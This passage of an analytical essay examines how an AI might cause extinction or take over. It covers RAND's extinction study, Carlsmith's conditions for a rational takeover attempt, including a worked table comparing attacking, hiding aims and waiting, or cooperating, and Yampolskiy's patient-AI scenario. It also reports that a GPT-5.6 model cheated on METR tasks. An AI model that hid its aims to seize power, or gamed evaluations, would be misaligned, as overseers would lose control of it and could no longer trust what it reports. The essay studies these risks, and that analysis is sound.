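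The calculation doesn't apply to copies of an AI, because they don't decide independently. A million copies of a model with no tendency to use such a recipe may be nearly as safe as one, but a single faulty round of training could raise the number of willing users from zero to a million.

### Three barriers to discovery

Even a very capable AI would fall far short of an oracle. Nielsen describes three barriers between the two: intellectual, resource and experimental.

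The intellectual barrier is the difficulty of having the right idea. For many problems in design and mathematics, a solution is easy to check but hard to find. Faster hardware may not help much. If each extra part of a problem doubles the work, a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. Nielsen expects that even a superintelligence would struggle with some of these problems.

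The resource barrier is the cost of discovering a recipe for ruin, which could be high even if the recipe is cheap to follow. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson, an elementary particle, were very clever, but they still had to build an enormous and expensive particle accelerator. Their intelligence did help, since better detectors probably reduced the cost. An AI might also use its intelligence to raise the money.

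People argue most about the experimental barrier. Some of those who feared superintelligence used to assume that it could speed up all of science just by thinking, which experienced scientists found ridiculous. Nielsen thinks the need for experiments depends on the subject. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, no one could work out what is inside the human body without looking, because that depends on billions of years of accidents. The same is true of the climate, psychology and much of astronomy. A cleverer investigator may need fewer observations in these subjects but would still need some.

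Thought can replace experiment where people already have an accurate theory that includes the relevant accidents of history. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Its discoverers didn't need a laboratory, because they could work it out from existing ideas about computation.

Water is a harder case. In principle, its behaviour follows from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. But as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, nobody had derived even the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how water flows, from it. He expects that existing theories have many such higher-level laws as undiscovered consequences, and that a superintelligence would eventually deduce many of them. If so, the need for experiments in physics and chemistry is less of a barrier than it now looks.

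The barrier to designing Ice-9 would be mainly intellectual, because physicists already have the underlying theory and the hard part is working out its consequences. A scheme that depended on how living things, weather or governments responded would need far more observation. But an AI doesn't have to repeat published experiments. Nielsen points out that AI systems surpassed the best human scientists at designing proteins by training on public data.

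### Proofs and proteins in late 2026

Results from November 2026 show how much the experimental barrier matters. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

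The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That same evening, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 parts had compiled without errors and that one independent checking program had accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

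Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 20 November. It was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The problem is a purely mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, so solving it required no physical experiments. Deriving those equations from quantum mechanics, the task Nielsen wrote about, is a different problem.

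OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* appeared four days later. It reports that the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without the specialised biology models that people normally use. The first experiment aimed to make small proteins that bind (stick) to a chosen target protein. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%. Even in this experiment, specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test.

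GPT-6 did much better when it started from working proteins. In a second round, it rewrote parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins, and 70% of the new versions in one group and 66% in another still bound. This fits Nielsen's account, because a working protein already embodies many of the facts that a designer starting from nothing would have to guess.

An 11% success rate is workable if a laboratory can test a few hundred designs, but it took those tests to show which 35 worked. Binding is also only the first requirement for a useful protein. A new medicine would have to survive in the body, reach the right place and cause no serious harm, and researchers would have to test each of these separately. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) had already explained that AI was advancing more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends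 on laboratory work, although it also described AI beginning to speed that work up.

The proofs show that the intellectual barrier can fall quickly, so after 2026 it would be rash to count on dangerous ideas being too hard for an AI to think of. The protein results suggest that the experimental barrier falls more slowly. Laboratory work also takes space, materials and time, which other people may notice.

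The designer of a recipe for ruin could perhaps test its parts, but the only complete test would be the catastrophe itself. By contrast, a computer can check an entire proof without risk, and a laboratory can throw away the 287 proteins that failed. Anyone attempting to destroy the world would have to rely on a theory that had not been fully tested, and a failed first attempt might warn everyone else. An AI that needed to be sure of success would therefore have more reason to hold back than one willing to gamble.

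### Why argument can't settle the question

People who doubt that AI could destroy humanity often ask for a detailed account of how it would happen. Nielsen quotes an AI investor's complaint that the "doomers" never give a convincing one. In reply, Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well for or against the danger, whether or not it is real.

First, the most persuasive argument would itself be dangerous. Instructions for making Ice-9 would convince any sceptic that it was possible, but they would also let any reader freeze the sea. Even partial instructions would bring that outcome closer. Nielsen therefore thinks the vagueness that frustrates critics is something to "celebrate and preserve". When he published the text of his 2026 talk, he removed a section of specific examples, although everything in it was already public, because he saw no good reason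 to collect such details in one place.

Bostrom describes a similar dilemma for a scientist who discovers something dangerous and wants colleagues to stop publishing. They are unlikely to stop unless they know the reason, but explaining it would reveal the discovery. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. The map would have the same problem, because people could use it to find those technologies as well as to avoid them.

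The second paradox is that a strong enough argument tends to prevent what it predicts. Nielsen's example is climate change, where better evidence has helped shift investment. When he wrote in 2023, renewable energy use had been growing by about 15% a year and fossil fuel use by no more than a few percent. If a warning works, the disaster doesn't happen, and people may later remember the warning as a false alarm.

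The third is that people can't describe in detail a route to catastrophe that takes superhuman intelligence to find. Novelists have the same trouble writing characters much cleverer than themselves. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this limit on prediction "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen adds that the wall isn't entirely opaque, because no intelligence could prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics. So people can be confident that an AI running on chips would need electricity, even if they can't guess its plans.

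The lack of a published recipe for ruin is weak evidence that none exists, because responsible people who knew of one would keep quiet about it. The usual reason for dismissing a danger, that nobody can describe it, is therefore weaker here. But silence is not evidence for a recipe either, and anyone can hide a bad argument by claiming that the details are too dangerous to share. People can still discuss, in abstract terms, how large the search is, which barriers apply, and what an attacker would need afterwards. That is enough to find mistakes in an argument, though probably not enough to change many minds. Nielsen thinks people on both sides mostly fall back on the views of their own "tribe".

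### Destruction without control

Nielsen argues that people worry too much about whether AIs will escape human control. He thinks the amount of destructive power AI makes available matters more, whether people or machines use it. He regards an AI takeover as a special case of the vulnerable world hypothesis, in which the superintelligence is itself a kind of recipe for ruin.

This is a sensible way to think about catastrophe, because the harm would be the same whoever caused it. It works less well for takeover, because lasting rule requires detecting resistance, rewarding loyalty and keeping rivals out, and a recipe for ruin provides no way to do these things. It wouldn't provide a decisive strategic advantage either, since a recipe that is cheap and easy to follow can't give its owner a lasting lead. Once a second AI or a hostile government had the same recipe, it could destroy the world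 too, so neither side could rule.

An AI might instead threaten to use the recipe. But people might not believe the threat if the AI would also perish, and the AI would have to convince them it had the recipe without revealing it. An AI that wanted to rule would have a strong reason to stop anyone else from finding or using such a recipe. Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world is much stronger policing within countries and governance between them, which together come close to a singleton. So a recipe for ruin, though useless for governing, might give an AI or a frightened government an excuse to take control.

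Self-replicating micro-machines, if anyone could build them, might both destroy the old industrial system and build a new one to keep an AI running, whereas ice-9 could only destroy. An AI that dropped a crystal of ice-9 into the sea would kill most of the people who run power stations and make chips, and it would freeze the seawater that cools many of those stations. If the AI's data centres still depended on those people and power stations, the AI would soon shut down too.

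## Why killing everyone is harder than causing a catastrophe

Ice-9 would reach everyone because it would spread through every ocean by itself. Every real disaster has left survivors, and many forecasters expect an AI's attack to do the same. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters debated the chances of various catastrophes. The participant thought that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone.

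Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined this difficulty in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Vermeer also described the work in a Scientific American essay, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

### A hypothesis and an attempt to refute it

The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove this by working out in detail how an AI might kill everyone. They did not consider whether an AI would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

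Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Vermeer writes that the team doubted such figures were much use to policymakers. Looking for a scenario in which AI causes extinction at least shows what the obstacles to it are.

The method can refute the hypothesis more easily than it can confirm it. One convincing scenario would refute it, but failing to find one supports it only within the limits of the team's search, which covered nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a merely possible scenario doesn't contradict it.

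### The three verdicts

The RAND team "could find no plausible way" for an AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Vermeer argues that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads were used. The smoke would block less sunlight than the debris from the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to make all farmland radioactive.

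Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, although other modellers expect less smoke and a milder outcome. Even with that many deaths, about three billion people would survive.

The report was less reassuring about pathogens. It could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and it could not rule it out. Vermeer's essay goes a little further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In both, the main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would still have to reach them.

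The team concluded that an AI couldn't cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people would move to places that were still habitable, if necessary near the poles. They called deliberately heating the planet much further "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. An attempt would need huge industrial capacity and would have to stay hidden for a long time, and people could make the same attempt without AI.

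The paper concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three areas unless somebody intended it, and that even then the obstacles would be large. But it examined the areas mostly one at a time. It noted that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Showing that people would probably survive each disaster alone doesn't show that they would survive all three together.

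### From 99.99% to everyone

Vermeer imagines a disease that kills 99.99% of people. More than 800,000 would survive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99996% of the world's 8.2 billion people to leave only 3,000. The survivors would also tend to be the hardest people to reach, because they would be living in remote places or already in isolation. Killing the last 0.01% might therefore take more effort than killing everyone else.

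Luisa Rodriguez studied such survivors' prospects in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). She assumed disasters of increasing severity and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Deaths and other damage | Survivors | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, with infrastructure and climate intact | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
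| 90%, with major damage to both | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99%, with extensive damage to infrastructure and a temporary change in climate | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999%, before counting other damage | 80,000 to 8,000 | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

Rodriguez's optimism rests partly on a "grace period" of between a year and a decade, when survivors could live on leftover supplies while learning to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers and already have many of these skills. But survival also depends heavily on local knowledge. She recounts that the more than 100 trained and well-supplied explorers of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

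She puts the smallest population that could sustain itself at 100 to 1,000 people, even lower than Vermeer's estimate of a few thousand. Yet she thinks extinction would be more likely than not with 8,000 survivors. These judgements are compatible because a population can be large enough to avoid inbreeding and still starve.

Rodriguez also shows why it helps survivors to be scattered. Suppose there are 800 groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups and the same odds, it is about 45%. A drought that kills one group will usually spare another on a different continent, so humanity can survive even when almost every group dies out.

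A hostile AI would undermine this protection. If it had a way to find one hidden group, it could probably use the same method to find the others. If there were an even chance that this method was good enough to find and kill them all, the chance of extinction would be at least 50%, whether there were 80 groups or 80,000. Rodriguez's estimates are for people recovering from a disaster and explicitly leave out second catastrophes, so they are of little use for predicting whether people would survive an AI that was hunting them.

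### The four requirements

The RAND team listed four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the key physical systems involved;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
4. the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They did not study takeover, which has different requirements.

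An AI doesn't need to want to kill anyone to take over, only to have a goal that power would help it reach. Once it had taken over, it might cause extinction without aiming to. Redwood Research estimates that, after a takeover, the largest source of extinction risk, at about 15%, is industrial expansion by AIs that don't care enough about people to leave them room. AIs that actively want to kill people add only about 4%. RAND's first requirement, an objective of causing extinction, therefore applies much more to an AI attacking a world that people still run than to one that already rules it.

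An AI would need some control over physical systems either to cause extinction or to rule, but not necessarily the same systems. Extinction would require access to a means of killing, while ruling would require control over things people depend on, such as electricity, money and communications, or over the officials who manage them, as dictators usually have.

An AI could keep human help more easily in a takeover than in an attempt to kill everyone. Almost nobody would knowingly help to exterminate humanity, so an AI attempting it would have to deceive its helpers until very late. An AI seeking only power could have allies who knew what it was doing and expected a share of the rewards. Redwood Research notes that killing fewer people might help an AI retain such allies during a transition. The AI would still have to hide its preparations from everyone else, at least until it was too strong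 to stop.

The clearest difference is the fourth requirement, that the AI can maintain its machines without people. The RAND team included it because an AI would have to keep pursuing survivors after society had begun to collapse, when nobody was left to do that work. An AI that ruled a living population could make people do it. Even an AI seeking extinction would need to pursue survivors only if its first attack left some.

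Axios gives a different list for loss of control. An AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Both lists include hiding its actions and gaining access to real-world systems, but only RAND's includes the aim of causing extinction and the ability to survive without people.

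### Whether people can anticipate a superintelligence

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, published a critique the following month, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that the RAND team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, and that three people had in effect tried to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than they were. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar view of a contest between humans and such an AI. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accompanies a chapter titled "We'd Lose".

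A reader of the critique replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious first step was to give a counterexample, which the Observatory didn't do. Nielsen's paradoxes explain why a good counterexample might never appear: it would be either dangerous to publish or beyond human ability to find. This makes the objection hard to dismiss but also impossible to test.

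The strongest argument in the RAND study applies beyond the three areas it examines. People are numerous, live in very different places and can isolate themselves when they see a threat. Any method of killing everyone, including one nobody has thought of, would have to overcome all of this. A technology like ice-9 would do so easily if it were physically possible. The study therefore shows what an unknown method would have to achieve, but not whether one exists.

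Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. The RAND study also leaves that question open. In *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), Moon, Geist, Meyer and colleagues later took another approach to the problem, deriving three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. These indicators might reveal growing danger without anyone having to guess an AI's plan, but they wouldn't help determine whether the plan could kill everyone.

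### Whether extinction is too strict a test

The Observatory's second objection was that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory argued that taking control is far easier than causing extinction, and that an AI in control could later cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked.

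The percentage is a poor measure of what the conquest required. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had also died in the preceding days, and a German army was already in the country, ready to occupy it and able to bomb other cities. The occupation then relied on troops and on Dutch officials who kept their jobs. It ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. A frightening attack can bring a quick surrender when the attacker has an army to enforce it, and an AI would need a substitute for that army.

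The Dutch could also expect most of their people to survive under occupation. People who believed that an AI meant to exterminate them would have no reason to give up. An AI seeking control would presumably promise to spare people, who would have to decide whether to believe it.

A reader defended the study by saying that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and that the critique was judging it against a different one. That is a fair defence of the report, but it works less well for Vermeer's essay, which also concludes that society shouldn't shut down AI development to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He bases this mainly on AI's expected benefits, and he supports safety research. But anyone deciding whether to stop would also have to consider a takeover that left most people alive, which the team didn't study. The Existential Risk Observatory itself found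 the full report more nuanced than the essay. It said the report treats two of the three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons as serious risks, even though neither would be likely to cause human extinction.

Redwood Research's estimates partly support the critics. Redwood puts the chance that the takeover itself would cause extinction at only about 5%, assuming that later industrial expansion doesn't. Its overall estimate is 25%, which covers any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, and most of that risk comes from what the AIs do after they have won. These numbers are guesses, but they show how someone can accept that killing everyone in a single campaign is very hard and still consider extinction a substantial risk.

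### When the survivors have still lost

A catastrophe could defeat humanity even if it left survivors. Epidemics and conquest after 1492 killed perhaps 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The survivors' descendants live there today, but other people took control of most of the land. Rodriguez would consider a comparable worldwide loss very unlikely to lead to extinction, but it could still end human rule if an AI were there to take over.

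Whether the AI would then keep killing depends on how much the survivors threatened it. *But why would the AI kill us?* asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and raises the possibility that people would create other AIs. Scattered farmers couldn't do that, although their descendants might. An AI far stronger than the survivors could prevent this by watching them and destroying any new chip factory. Redwood Research expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to take over without doing so.

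Another argument is that outcomes between these extremes would be unstable. People who had seen billions die would resist desperately, so the AI would either lose or have a strong reason to keep killing. Their defences might also fail suddenly, because armies, hospitals and factories depend on one another. But the history of the Americas suggests that a population can suffer terrible losses, stop being a military threat and survive under someone else's rule.

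The Europeans, however, had ships, farms and workshops that kept working when the people they had conquered died. AI today has no such separate base. According to the passage quoted by The Sociable, the RAND authors expect that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The survivors could then outlive the AI without having to fight it. In the comments on its critique, the Observatory argued that an AI in control would be in no hurry and could take billions of years over its plans, but that would be true only if the AI could keep its own machines running in the meantime.

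## Strategic planning and long operations without human help

An AI could take its time after defeating humanity, but before then it would have to choose when to act and carry out a long project that people would try to stop. Its timing would depend on what it stood to gain and lose. Success would depend largely on autonomous operation, the ability to complete long, many-step projects in the real world without human direction or rescue.

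### Conditions for a rational takeover attempt

Many writers argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought people used this idea, called instrumental convergence, too loosely. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and a 2025 essay, Carlsmith listed what must be true before a takeover attempt makes sense for a particular AI.

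Some of the conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to search through possible plans, compare them and carry one out, and its behaviour must come from this kind of planning. A language model may be able to write an excellent plan on request but produce most of its output without planning. The AI must also stick to its plan, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. Finally, it must consider a takeover and not dismiss the idea. A person fetching coffee doesn't usually think of conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up.

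The AI must also have goals that are at least partly about outcomes in the world, and those outcomes must be far enough in the future that it has time to gain and use power. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to seize more computing power, even if that would help.

Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because a good assistant or employee meets them too. He finds the argument about long-term goals weaker. A customer might want an AI to help a company grow over five years, but there is little commercial demand for one that cares about the next million years. Training could still produce that concern by accident, for example if an AI learned to minimise harm and applied this goal to the distant future.

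The remaining conditions concern incentives. Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with roughly even odds of getting away with it. Her decision depends on five things:

- her satisfaction with keeping her job and behaving normally;
- her ambition, meaning how much she wants $10 million that she would have to spend on the run;
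- her inhibitions about lying and stealing;
- her chance of success;
- her aversion to failure, especially to getting caught.

An AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover would weigh the same five things, and people can influence all of them. Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI wants "motivation control" and shaping what it can do "option control". Societies use both against crime when they teach children that theft is wrong and make it difficult.

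### The assumption of an easy victory

Carlsmith's main criticism of the classic arguments, including Bostrom's and much of Yudkowsky's writing, is that they assume an AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. On that assumption, the AI needn't worry about failure. Its inhibitions hardly matter either, because an AI with rules against lying and killing could look for a route that technically breaks neither. Only its ambition would still matter, and even a slight preference for ruling the world would be enough to motivate a takeover.

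An AI has reason to take over the world for a small gain only if it would give up little else it values by doing so. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith replies with the example of a person who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the next week with their family. If taking over the world meant a month away from home, they would make the paperclip, accept a small doubt about whether it exists, and stay with their family.

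Whether an AI would want to take over also depends on the kind of takeover available to it. Carlsmith points out that someone might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want it if the only way to get it was to destroy it with nuclear weapons. An AI whose only weapon was a recipe for ruin would face a similar choice.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were very fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Many slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and some of them would have spent a long time improving the security around the new one. Rival companies' AIs would also be advancing quickly.

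He is less optimistic about groups of AIs. Like Bostrom and Karnofsky, he doubts that people could count on powerful AIs to restrain one another, and he notes that AIs could be dangerous without cooperating, since each might independently stop taking instructions. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability condition" for a situation in which people stay in charge only because AIs choose not to seek power or because active restrictions hold. He thinks the world is heading for one. An AI that isn't certain to win has a harder decision to make, but people would still depend on what it decides.

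### Attacking now, waiting or cooperating

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives interact. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0, and has three options.

1. It attacks now, with a 30% chance of success. This option is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average.
2. It hides its aims and waits until it is stronger. There is a 50% chance that people will first replace it or discover what it wants, which would leave it with 10. Otherwise it attacks with a 90% chance of success. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50.
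3. It tells its developers what it wants, gives up the idea of a takeover and gets part of what it wants in return. It values this at 40, even allowing for the chance that they will replace it later.

With these numbers the AI waits. The table shows what happens when one or two of them change.

| Change to the example | Attack now | Wait | Cooperate | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | 40 | Wait |
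| The chance of lasting through the wait falls from 50% to 30% | 30 | 34 | 40 | Cooperate |
| Inhibitions take 25 off the value of a successful takeover | 22.5 | 38.75 | 40 | Cooperate |
| A failed attempt is worth −50 | −5 | 47.5 | 40 | Wait |
| The chance of lasting through the wait is 20%, and cooperation is worth only 20 | 30 | 26 | 20 | Attack now |
| An attack succeeds 99% of the time, now or later | 99 | 54.5 | 40 | Attack now |

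The last row shows the situation in the classic arguments. If success is nearly certain, even strong inhibitions make no difference, because subtracting 25 from the value of victory still leaves an immediate attack worth about 74.

When success is less certain, modest changes matter a great deal. An AI with moderate inhibitions prefers to cooperate even though it would still rather rule. Making failure worse mostly discourages early attacks, because they are the most likely to fail. In the next-to-last row, the AI attacks despite a 70% chance of failure, because it has little to gain by cooperating and will probably be gone if it waits. This row is the most worrying for anyone who assumes that a rational AI would act only when it was strong. Sotala describes a similar case, in which an AI strikes early because it fears a rival.

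The value of cooperating depends on whether the AI believes what people promise. If it thinks they are only 50% likely to keep their word, an offer worth 40 falls to 20. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubted that the calculation would favour people once an AI was capable enough to help build its successors. People would need a reliable way to check the AI's work and reward it fairly afterwards, and the commenter was not very optimistic about any of the existing proposals.

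The example also assumes that the AI has one set of values and can estimate its chances of success well. Real systems may have neither property. An AI that overestimated its chances could attack when the true odds were hopeless.

### Whether an AI could wait for decades

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people worry too much about sudden takeovers. An advanced AI might be functionally immortal, so it would lose little by waiting decades. It could use that time to build trust and gain a role in power grids, telecommunications, finance, health care and supply chains. People would hand over more and more control because it was convenient. By the time the AI acted openly, they would depend on it too heavily to resist. An AI that still needs human workers to keep its machines running has a further reason to wait.

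The argument is strongest where the AI gains power by waiting and loses nothing. But a stored model has influence only as long as someone runs it, and that period can be short. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, added results for five successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 to its public log of measurements.

Even small yearly risks add up over a long wait. An AI with a 10% chance each year of losing its position, through replacement, retraining or discovery, would have about a 12% chance of lasting 20 years. With a yearly risk of 50%, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million.

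An AI that kept its position would also have to keep up with newer ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have recently been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. A model that is the strongest this winter may be well behind by the summer. Because a decisive strategic advantage is relative, a model could lose its best chance if it stayed the same while its rivals improved.

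Replacement matters less if a model's successors have the same goals. Carlsmith notes that successive generations of AI may share the same alignment flaws, in which case no single model would have to last for decades. An early model could do nothing and rely on a later one to act. But it couldn't test or instruct the later model, and developers would have had more time to find and fix the shared flaw.

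Secrecy is another problem for a patient AI with many copies. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of revealing its aims. With a million copies, there would be an average of one slip per day, and the chance of getting through a week without one would be less than one in a thousand. People might ignore some of the slips or mistake them for ordinary errors, but they would have about 7,300 days to notice one during a 20-year plan.

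Yampolskiy's scenario therefore seems most plausible late in the process, when an AI already has a secure position and successors it can rely on. By then people would have lost much of their control without a fight. A model that its developers plan to replace within months has far more reason to act quickly.

### Plans that nobody can rehearse

People and machines usually become good at something by practising it. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go by having it play 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Go has fixed rules, and a computer can immediately determine who has won. Nobody has a comparable simulator of governments, armies and eight billion people. An AI could build one, but it might not discover the simulator's mistakes until it acted in the real world.

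Long plans are fragile even when each step is likely to work. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 95% chance, the whole plan has a 36% chance. With 99% per step, the figure rises to 82%. Ordinary projects do better because people notice mistakes and try again. If each step in the first plan could be retried once at the same odds, the overall chance would rise from 36% to 95%. But in a secret plan against opponents, a failed step may alert them, making a second attempt harder or impossible.

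Coups are probably the closest human comparison to an AI takeover. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Most plotters knew their governments well, had soldiers on their side and presumably acted only when they thought they could win, yet about half the attempts failed. The successes show that people can sometimes seize power without a full rehearsal. But each coup had to succeed in only one country, and its plotters could learn from earlier coups elsewhere, whereas an AI trying to take over the world would have no earlier example.

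The July 1944 plot to overthrow Hitler, planned by experienced German staff officers, shows how a false start can spoil the real attempt. On 15 July one of them, General Friedrich Olbricht, ordered troops to move before the planned assassination. The bomb never went off, and he had to claim the movement was an exercise. When the bomb did explode five days later, Olbricht waited hours before giving the main orders, partly because he couldn't explain away a second false alarm. Hitler had survived, and the coup collapsed that night.

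Their opponents also adapted. People who discover a plan change their behavior in response. A very capable planner could anticipate many of these responses, and could have copies of itself play the opponents. But it couldn't count on anticipating all of them, because people often surprise even those who know them well. It also couldn't know how much its opponents had already discovered, since they might hide it.

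An able AI would probably respond by relying less on prediction. It could avoid plans that need a precise sequence of events, keep several options open and change course quickly. If Carlsmith's condition that many routes are available holds, the AI could also lose some routes and continue with others. But improvising against opponents takes good judgement about unfamiliar situations, the ability on which AI has done worst in recent tests.

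### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of autonomous operation is METR's time horizon, which measures task difficulty by how long people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times their work. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

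A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. A long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

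A model with an average success rate of 50% may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would have helped with the mixed tasks. GPT-5 probably lacked a skill or some knowledge needed for the tasks it always failed, and identical copies would have lacked it too.

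By mid-2026, METR's test could no longer measure the strongest models reliably. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the 228 tasks took people that long. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR stood behind none of these figures. Only the lowest would reassure someone hiring a programmer, but the cheating also matters when judging what an uncooperative AI could do.

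On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

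A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a working week of 40 hours. At that rate of doubling, models would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months, or around the middle of 2028. This calculation only extends a trend, but it shows why a limit on planning that looks serious today may not last.

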